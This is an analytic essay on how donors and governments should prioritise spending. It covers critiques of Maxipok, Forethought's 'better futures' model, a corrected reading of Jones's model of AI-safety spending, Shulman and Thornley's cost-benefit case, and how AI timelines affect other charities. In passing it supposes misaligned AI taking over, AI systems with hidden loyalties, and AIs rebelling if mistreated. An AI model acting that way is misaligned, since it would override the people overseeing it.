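Their main example is a world where terrorists could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But if a surviving future without that government would be worth 100, creating it lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

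To separate the two effects, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks the baseline and x the action. The action's total gain is

(P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from changing the chance of catastrophe, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second is the gain from changing the quality of the future, here 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore does more harm than good, though it would be worth having if the original risk were above 5%.

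The example proves that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but a rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In practice nobody would know whether the loss was 5% or 0.5%, and trying to estimate it might lead to worse decisions than following the rule. To replace Maxipok, donors need to know how often it fails and what to do instead.

### The premise that futures are all or nothing

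Maxipok would be nearly always right if every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless, and if nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy.

Bostrom has suggested, as one reason to believe it, that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. But MacAskill and Assadi ask us to imagine an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

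A subtler version of Bostrom's idea is that people with cosmic wealth would spend nearly all of it on doing good, even if they cared only slightly about doing good, because beyond some point another galaxy would add nothing to their comfort. But some people might want to collect star systems for their own sake. Others might spend everything on a mistaken moral cause, such as building endless temples to their god.

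Dichotomy could also be true if value has a ceiling that is easy to reach. Imagine 100 billion people, all wonderfully happy, living in peace on an unspoiled Earth. Intuitively, no future could be so much better that we should accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it. If that society is near the ceiling, perhaps most surviving futures are too.

But there doesn't seem to be a matching limit on how bad suffering can get. A hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems, so even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering would then make human survival bad in expectation, and Maxipok would be bad advice.

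The third possibility is that the best use of resources is so much better than the others that only futures devoted to it have much value. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best thing "valorium". There is little evidence either way. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. But few people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for three days of the best possible experience followed by a decade of nothing much. That suggests the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than those moments, although our imaginations may be too limited to judge.

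Even if valorium exists, several groups might divide the universe. If those who want to make valorium control 30% of the universe, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better. With thousands of groups, the good and bad ones might average out, leaving a total that is hard to shift, but early decisions could still change what share goes to groups with better values.

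MacAskill and Assadi's last argument is that nobody should be sure of Dichotomy. If a donor is 80% sure of it, a programme that makes surviving futures 5% better if Dichotomy is false, and does nothing if it is true, has an expected gain of 1%. When survival is likely, that is about as good as lowering extinction risk by a percentage point. A defender of Dichotomy could answer that the stakes are much higher if it is true, so it should get more weight than its probability suggests. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning leads to fanaticism, because it means always favouring whichever theory has the highest stakes.

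I think their case against Dichotomy in its strict form succeeds, but defenders of Maxipok can manage with less.

Perhaps most lock-ins that would make the future worse would remove more than 90% of its value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and donors who follow Maxipok would try to prevent them. On that view, stopping a permanent global dictatorship is existential-risk work, and part of the dispute is about what to call such work. The substantive disagreement is over changes that would leave the future, say, 60% as good as it might have been.

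### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still put survival first, on the grounds that the effects of every other change eventually fade. This argument is awkward for AI-risk research, because an AI that killed every human might go on to settle the stars, and civilisation originating on Earth would then continue. If only the end of that civilisation has lasting effects, donors should worry about whatever could end it and drop work on aligning AI.

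MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AGI is one possible cause, and space settlement is another, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to hit targets light years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. The first groups to claim territory might then keep it for good. Even brief power could matter if a dictator used ten years in office to secure another twenty and reached AGI within that time.

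Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in. MacAskill disagreed more sharply, replying to Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*. He gave less than a 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and more than a 50% chance that something will meaningfully affect its long-term value. He added that the second figure should be lower if the effect must also be predictable.

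The first figure is so low partly because he counts AIs as survivors. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubts that such AIs would matter morally. In the symposium, Colbourn estimated that without a global moratorium on superintelligence, there is about a 90% chance that misaligned AI will wipe out the biosphere this century.

MacAskill's percentages also don't account for how much value is at stake. A 50% chance of changing the future's value by 1% has an expected effect of 0.5% of that value, which is half the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything.

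### How much room there is for improvement

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a simple model to compare the stakes, in which the value of the future is S × F. S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio is

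S·(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)·F]

The ratio is about 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. For someone who thinks S is only 10% and F is 50%, the ratio is one-ninth, so catastrophe is the larger problem.

Nobody knows how to make the future perfect, but the ratio of 36 also applies to partial progress. To do at least as much good as a dollar spent on quality, a dollar spent on survival must remove at least 36 times as large a share of its problem. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) makes the same point with a more modest target: raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating catastrophic risk.

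Forethought guesses that the problem of mediocre futures is about 100 times larger in scale than the problem of catastrophe, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, those guesses favor work on mediocre futures by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Forethought claims only that the two problems are roughly comparable in priority, because it is least certain about tractability. This caution seems right, since a foundation can pay for alignment research or stockpile masks without anyone's permission, but rules for space or for the rights of AIs need governments, and often treaties. Work on mediocre futures might also take too long to produce results before superintelligence arrives.

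AI safety itself is the best evidence on the other side. MacAskill remembers when the field seemed hopelessly speculative and donors had almost nowhere to give except two research institutes, but it now has dozens of organisations.

The broad appeal of survival is also a reason for donors to fund something else, since popular causes attract other funders. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-point risk of everyone in the country dying. MacAskill takes this as a sign of how much money could eventually go to preventing catastrophe. Tremlett doubts it, because officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. Until the money appears, the argument gives donors only a weak reason to leave survival to others.

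Forethought also argues that the worlds at greatest risk of catastrophe may have the least valuable futures if they survive. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. But if a donor's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the expected F is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if F were 10%.

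### Two problems that must both go right

Because the model multiplies two numbers, neglecting either one can keep the product low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a separate 90% chance that people waste nearly all of the future's value. The chance of avoiding both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving one problem completely raises it to 10%. Halving the chance of failure in both raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%.

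Both plans remove 90 percentage points of failure, either all from one problem or 45 from each. Splitting does three times as well even if every point costs the same, and its advantage grows if the last few points are the hardest to remove. Other assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Success now | Solve takeover completely | Halve both chances of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem has a separate 90% chance of going wrong | 1% | 10% | 30% |
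| The second problem has only a 50% chance of going wrong | 5% | 50% | 41% |
| Aligned AI would fix the second problem half the time | 5.5% | 55% | 43% |
| The two problems always go right or wrong together | 10% | 10% | 55% |

In the second row, halving both chances removes only 70 points. If all 90 points can be removed, the best plan puts most of the reduction, but not all of it, into the larger problem. It cuts the risk of takeover by 65 points and the other problem by 25, which leaves each at 25% and raises the chance of success to 56%.

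Costs matter as well. If removing a point from the second problem costs ten times as much as removing one from the first, a donor with just enough money to solve the first should spend all of it there.

The third row gives the strongest argument for concentrating on alignment. Solving takeover beats halving both problems if aligned AI has more than about a 31% chance of fixing the second problem when people would otherwise have failed. That chance depends on what the AI is aligned with. An AI that does whatever its owner wants would help a dictator carry out his plans, while one with good values of its own might talk him out of them.

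In the last row, preventing takeover alone achieves nothing, because every world that avoids it goes wrong in the other way. Donors should look for something that causes both problems, such as a reckless race between companies or countries.

The example is a better guide for a whole movement than for one person. Someone who can remove only one percentage point raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.1% by working on one problem, and to 1.1025% by splitting the effort. Almost any difference in skill or cost between the two problems would outweigh the advantage of splitting.

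### What donors would fund instead

MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Many of these involve AI but not AI takeover. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists possible projects, with a warning that many may be misguided or even harmful.

Some proposals would make it harder for a few people to seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader, or have loyalties that nobody can detect. Forethought suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

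Others concern digital minds, meaning AI systems whose welfare might matter morally. Societies may soon have to decide whether such systems can own themselves, receive wages or refuse mistreatment. Forethought thinks we don't yet know enough to make these decisions permanently, so it favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later.

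Space needs early rules because a company or country that captured much of the sun's energy could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Forethought proposes that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Few people care about this yet, so an advocate might meet little resistance.

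These projects can conflict with preventing takeover. A country with a large lead in AI could slow down to make its systems safe without being overtaken, but the same lead would make it easier for that country, or its leader, to dominate everyone else. Laws that protect AIs might instead help with both problems, since an AI that people treat well has less reason to rebel.

The usual grouping of causes also changes. MacAskill told Hutchinson that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. On that view, AI takeover is closer to human dictatorship than to an engineered pandemic, although longtermists have usually grouped takeover and pandemics together as extinction risks. AI-risk research would then have to cover people misusing obedient AI as well as AI that disobeys.

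Hutchinson agrees that the case for working on power concentration has become stronger, because alignment now looks more promising and American checks on power look weaker. But she suspects that some longtermists have changed their priorities for social reasons, and she still finds it hard to believe that most other changes will last as long as extinction.

In February 2026, MacAskill asked people at a summit on existential security to rank nine causes for a talented person who could work on anything. The 16 who answered put AI-enabled concentration of power first and misaligned AI second. Biosecurity came fifth, the wellbeing and rights of AIs seventh, and space governance last. The sample is small and self-selected, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that interest in the wider agenda is mostly about concentration of power.

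MacAskill estimates that longtermists and AI-safety groups still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are weighted equally, the next dollar would do 10 to 100 times as much good if spent on preventing concentrations of power, provided there was a useful project to fund. Often there isn't, so Forethought advises many people who want to improve surviving futures to build up skills or savings now and use them when there are more projects to join or fund.

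## Charles Jones's estimate of how much a country should spend

An AI catastrophe would kill a country's own citizens, so its government can ask how much to spend on preventing one without taking a view about the far future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, counts only people alive now and values their lives as US regulators do. He finds that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP every year on reducing AI risk in most of the cases he considers, and 15.8% in his main case.

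Charles Jones was an economist at Stanford when he wrote the paper. According to the author's note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a later article, he has been on leave and working as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026.

### Covid and the value of a life

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans. By his figures, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mainly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out how many deaths the reduced activity prevented, and spending 4% of GDP isn't worthwhile if it doesn't lower the risk.

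His second starting point is the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a statistical life. This figure comes from studies that ask people what they would pay to slightly lower their chance of dying this year, and from studies of the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is approximate. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

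If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 20 years, this is roughly 5% of GDP a year. That is the most a country should pay to remove the whole risk, so the right amount also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### The planner's choice

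In Jones's model, a planner divides the country's income y between consumption c and spending x on AI safety. If AI is going to kill everyone, it does so at the end of a fixed period, ten years in the main case. The planner chooses x to maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] · β · V, subject to c + x = y

Here u(c) is the value people get from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of survivors' remaining lives. The factor β discounts that value by about 1% a year. Spending on safety means consuming less now for a better chance of being alive later.

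The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ_0 + φ · δ_0 · e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ_0. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly that removable part shrinks as spending rises. To choose α, Jones asks what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on the problem for one year.

| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
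|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ_0) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger comes (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones also assumes that doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter, which makes very large sacrifices painful. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the main case more simply, saying that spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

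### When the best amount is zero

The planner should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more in lost consumption than it gains in safety. That dollar costs u′(y), the value of a little extra consumption when the country spends nothing on safety. It lowers the risk by α · φ · δ_0, and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. Spending therefore makes sense only if

α × [φ · δ_0 · βV ÷ u′(y)] > 1

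The part in brackets is the country's willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk. The $10 million life belongs to a 40-year-old with about 40 years left. Ten years later, 30 of those years remain, worth $7.5 million, and after discounting this comes to about 120 times a year's average consumption. Jones's model treats consumption and GDP as equal, so willingness to pay is

0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP

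Jones approximates α by multiplying ξ by the number of years, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5. The whole product is then 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so the planner should spend. If any one factor is five times smaller, the product falls to 0.6 and the best amount to spend is zero. That would happen if the initial risk were 0.2%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the initial risk.

### What Jones finds

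The results vary a good deal with the assumptions, though the best amount in each of these cases is above 5% of GDP a year:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
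| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future generations count as much as one more population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Making the money more effective can lower the best amount to spend, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. The last row assumes there will be as many future people as there are people alive now. Jones values each future person's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the total value at stake triples.

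Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain assumption at random from its range. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. Adding the future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of runs at zero to 15%. Letting the initial risk go as high as 10%, without the future generation, raised the average to 20.7% and cut the share at zero to 12.8%.

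The average is not itself a recommendation, because a planner must choose one amount without knowing which run resembles the real world, and the average of the best amounts may not be the best single choice. Jones also chose to spread each assumption evenly over its range, rather than basing the spread on data.

### Counting the cost for all ten years

In Jones's main case, a country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which is more than his own assumptions can support. Under those assumptions, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years. The spending totals almost 160% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The lives saved are worth about 40% of one year's GDP, a quarter of the cost.

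The error comes from the factor of ten in the spending rule. Ten years of spending buys ten times as much safety as one year but also costs ten times as much, and the model includes only the extra safety. Once the cost covers all ten years, the tens cancel and the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's approximation for α. Both figures are below 1, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

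With the same correction, the best amount falls to zero in every row of the results table except the last, where it falls from 29.5% to roughly 2.5%. The simulations use the same formula, so more than a third of the runs should have ended at zero.

Even after the correction, with the other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The size of the risk, which forecasters dispute, therefore matters much more than Jones's table implies.

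His smaller recommendations also need less support. In the August slides, he concludes that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. If the remaining life of each of 340 million Americans is valued at $7.5 million, spending $100 billion once would pay for itself by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 25,000. Whether it could lower the risk that much depends on what the money is spent on.

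### The effectiveness of spending

Jones chose the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk without basing it on an experiment or historical record. He also offers a rougher estimate based on elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In the March 2025 paper, he combines an elasticity of 0.01 with a 1% risk and gets 1.8% of GDP. In slides from July, he gets the same result from an elasticity of 0.1 and a 0.1% risk. He ends the slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of this spending.

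Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan studies rules that would cap both the monthly risk from AI and the delay to its development. In one scenario, a regulator can stay within both caps only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and the regulator has to commit to the caps before knowing whether research is that productive.

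In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed suggests that a planner who dislikes uncertain probabilities might follow the maxmin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. Such a planner would spend more if only the size of the risk is uncertain, but nothing if it is also plausible that the spending has no effect.

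### Whether the field could absorb the money

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that all AI capital investment in the United States will be 1.8% of GDP in 2026. Safety spending in Jones's main case would be almost nine times that. For comparison, Lashkari says the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, where it is much clearer which technologies to buy.

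Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to spend far more, estimate that AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over a decade. That is about $1 billion a year, less than a three-hundredth of Jones's 1%. Philanthropic spending on the field is too small to show what would happen if spending were hundreds of times larger. A sudden increase would probably raise existing researchers' pay before it brought many new researchers into the field.

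Safety research could absorb more money if it were spent on computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan models an AI company that divides its chips among safety research, building more capable models and serving paying customers. The scenario begins with 5% of the chips on safety and a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI advances to superhuman ability. The numbers come from one forecasting group's judgments, so they illustrate how safety research could use a great deal of computing power but don't measure what it would achieve. They also suggest that the main sacrifice may be the work those chips could otherwise have done.

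Another option is to slow AI down. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, calls a dramatic slowdown the only method we currently know. He doesn't expect one, because AI is too valuable. Justin Wolfers is more willing to give up some of that value. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he calculates that US investment in AI amounts to only a year or two of economic growth, and he thinks Americans should be more comfortable with losing that investment.

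A slowdown could also cause deaths if it delayed medical advances. Jones examined this trade-off in an earlier paper on how much risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. For people to whom extra consumption quickly loses value, the answer was 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying because of AI. The model of safety spending leaves out this trade-off because it takes the arrival of AI as given and treats safety as something to buy with money.

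### Whether the value of a life carries over

Regulators use the $10 million figure for accidents that kill a few people at a time. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this assumption against what the United States spends to protect itself from asteroids.

Judith Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon. Using the asteroid figure in his rule would cut the product from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero even without the correction for ten years of costs.

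However, low spending is weak evidence that Americans care little about extinction. A 2023 Pew survey cited by Chevalier found that only 9% of adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Spending may be low because voters are bad at judging tiny probabilities. They will find the risk from AI even harder to judge, since even experts disagree about it.

Chevalier's other objection is that a country that prevents extinction protects everyone but receives only its own share of the benefit, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. Other countries therefore have a reason to let that country pay. A planner who counts only the benefits to Americans will spend too little from the world's point of view, however carefully they value American lives.

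### Shulman and Thornley's case

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue from the interests of people now alive, but they begin with a list of measures to fund, including vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

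The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a world population of under 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to people already alive, and both amounts exceed the cost.

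Almost every assumption in this calculation is cautious except the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, but this restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. They also expect each dollar to reduce risk far more than Jones does. In his main case, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 points. Their programme consists of cheap early opportunities, which his curve does not include.

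The calculation is mostly a case for biosecurity. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, so the programme could pass the test even if its AI work achieved nothing. To pass on its own, the AI work would have to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is a small reduction to expect from a decade of research if the risk is anywhere near the 10% a century they take from Toby Ord.

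Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of cost-benefit analysis. If a government gave overwhelming weight to the loss of those generations, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley expect that policies based on cost-benefit analysis would provide most of the same safety, because the best projects pass the test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, they would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection then halved the second chance, it would reduce the risk by only another quarter of a point. People who care about later generations could still pay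 for projects such as refuges. Contributions of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### A comparison with other causes

Both calculations compare safety spending with what taxpayers would otherwise consume. A project can be an excellent use of tax money by that standard but a poor use of a donation, because a donor deciding between AI risk and malaria has a much better alternative than taxpayers' consumption. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that good charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million.

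To compare the causes fairly, a donor would count lives everywhere and compare what each dollar buys. The table's figures are averages over each whole programme. They use Jones's main case, with a GDP of $31 trillion and a world population of 8 billion, and Shulman and Thornley's minimum of 5 billion deaths.

| Programme | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved anywhere |
|---|---|---|
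| Jones: one year's GDP cuts the risk by 0.25 points | $36 million | $1.6 million |
| Shulman and Thornley: $400 billion cuts it by 0.1 points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's best guess of 0.5 points | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| Malaria nets | – | $3,000–$5,000 |

Jones's main case fails even the government's test, because it costs more than $10 million per American life saved. Shulman and Thornley's programme easily passes, but on their best guess it costs at least three times as much per life saved as bed nets. Jones triples the value of survival when he includes a future generation. Doing the same here would make Shulman and Thornley's programme roughly as cost-effective as bed nets, but Jones's main case would still cost more than $500,000 per life.

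These averages may understate the value of AI-risk research, since the next project in a small field could be much better than the average for $400 billion of spending, most of which would go to pandemic defences. To match nets, $1 billion of AI work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0025 to 0.004 percentage points. Neither calculation covers animal welfare.

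## How AI timelines change what to fund and when

The planner in Jones's model knows the year AI might kill everyone, but donors have to guess. Their AI timelines, meaning their estimates of when AGI will arrive, matter for health and animal charities as well as for AI-risk research, because a vaccine or a campaign against cages can take ten years to help anyone, and AGI might arrive first. Short timelines also give donors a reason to give sooner, since money left unspent when AGI arrives may be useless.

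### Undercut or outweighed

AI can count against a project in two ways, which some donors confuse when they conclude that short timelines make work on every other cause pointless, or nearly so. AI undercuts a project if it removes the value the project would have had, for instance by curing malaria before a vaccine programme gets going. A project that still works can also be outweighed by AI-risk research, if that research does more good with the same money. AGI in 2032 would not undercut a bed net that saves a child this year, but AI-risk research might still outweigh the net.

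Of the ways AI could undercut the value of other work, catastrophe is the simplest to account for. A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few years should discount any benefits due after that by about 10%. Those benefits would be nearly worthless only to someone who was nearly certain of extinction. Few people ever treated the risk of nuclear war as a reason to fund only its prevention.

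If AGI goes well, whether it makes a project redundant depends on what the project needs. A new malaria drug mostly needs scientific discovery, which is where AI is strongest, and no industry will be using AI to oppose it. Ending factory farming needs cheap substitutes for meat, customers who will eat them and laws that let companies sell them, and the meat companies will have AI too. AI is least likely to make a project redundant if the project needs several kinds of change at once, especially cultural or legal change, and if its opponents gain as much from AI as it does. Even medical projects depend on politics, since excellent HIV drugs exist but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and staff that got them to patients.

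Defenders of animal work add that factories for cultured meat would take years to build. This point is weaker, because investors could build many factories at once if AI had designed an efficient process and the economy were booming. It is harder to predict whether people would eat the meat. Most people now buy factory-farmed products, so an AI that served their preferences might make factory farming cheaper and larger.

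AI can also make other work more valuable. Restricting the ingredients of biological weapons does only moderate good while hardly anyone knows how to make the weapons. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle and the same restrictions protect many more people.

Another argument for dropping other causes is that AI will change so much that donors should save their money and choose again once things settle down. But charities that stop work lose staff and expertise, and some of what they learn now, such as whether chickens feel pain, will probably still be true afterwards. Forecasts of total upheaval have also failed in the past. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single world government would control all the major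 weapons. None of these happened, and treaties and conventional armies continued to matter. Russell's mistake doesn't discredit today's forecasts, but it is a reason to assign some probability to slow change.

The same unpredictability undermines much of the work on AI, since safety techniques may not work on later systems and regulations may bind companies that no longer lead the field. If AI will solve malaria, perhaps it will solve AI safety too. Some of the work may also backfire, since worry about AI risk helped to motivate people who founded and funded AI companies. The two cases differ somewhat, because an AI grant can do good by changing how AGI arrives, while a slow health programme can help only if the world is still recognisable afterwards. Still, a donor who rejects a ten-year health programme because nobody can see that far ahead should apply the same test to a ten-year AI programme.

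### What an early payoff is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI ends a project's usefulness. The chance that the project is still useful in year t is then 0.9^t. A project whose benefits arrive equally in years 1 to 5 keeps

(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ÷ 5 ≈ 74%

of its value. A project whose benefits arrive equally in years 5 to 24 keeps only about 26%, so it has to start out 2.8 times as good to be the better choice. The gap depends heavily on the yearly chance:

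| Yearly chance that AI ends the project's usefulness | Value kept, benefits in years 1–5 | Value kept, benefits in years 5–24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 65% |
| 10% | 74% | 26% |
| 20% | 54% | 8% |

Shorter timelines to transformative AI (TAI) would lower the estimated value of deworming pills, because much of their benefit is higher earnings when the treated children grow up. GiveWell discounted such benefits at 4% a year, partly to allow for events that might upend the world. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post, calculates that raising the rate to 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by about 45%. Bed nets would lose much less, because they last about three years and a child who survives because of one can later enjoy any benefits AGI brings.

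Tristan Cook, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied AI timelines to spending on health and animal charities in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*. Cook contrasts fast interventions, such as pain relief, with slow ones, such as schooling or animal welfare laws. In one of his examples, the best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. To match those ratios, suppose the fast one yields 5 units of good next year and the slow one yields 1 unit a year for 20 years. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI ends the benefits, the slow one has an expected yield of 7.9 units and the fast one 4.5. If the chance is 20%, each has an expected yield of about 4 units.

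Cook therefore suggests that these funders consider preparing to spend everything on fast interventions if they get a year's warning of AGI. One commenter thought this was close to parody, because a funder who knew AGI was a year away should surely try to influence it.

That is the objection that other causes are outweighed, and it applies to the whole discussion of undercutting. People who favour AI-risk research mostly argue that AI matters more than anything else, and they can accept that bed nets still work. Suppose the slow project above is worth 100 units per dollar without AI and 26 with a 10% yearly discount. The discount then changes the ranking only if AI-risk research is worth between 26 and 100 units per dollar. At 1,000, the research ranks higher with or without the discount, and at 10 it ranks lower either way.

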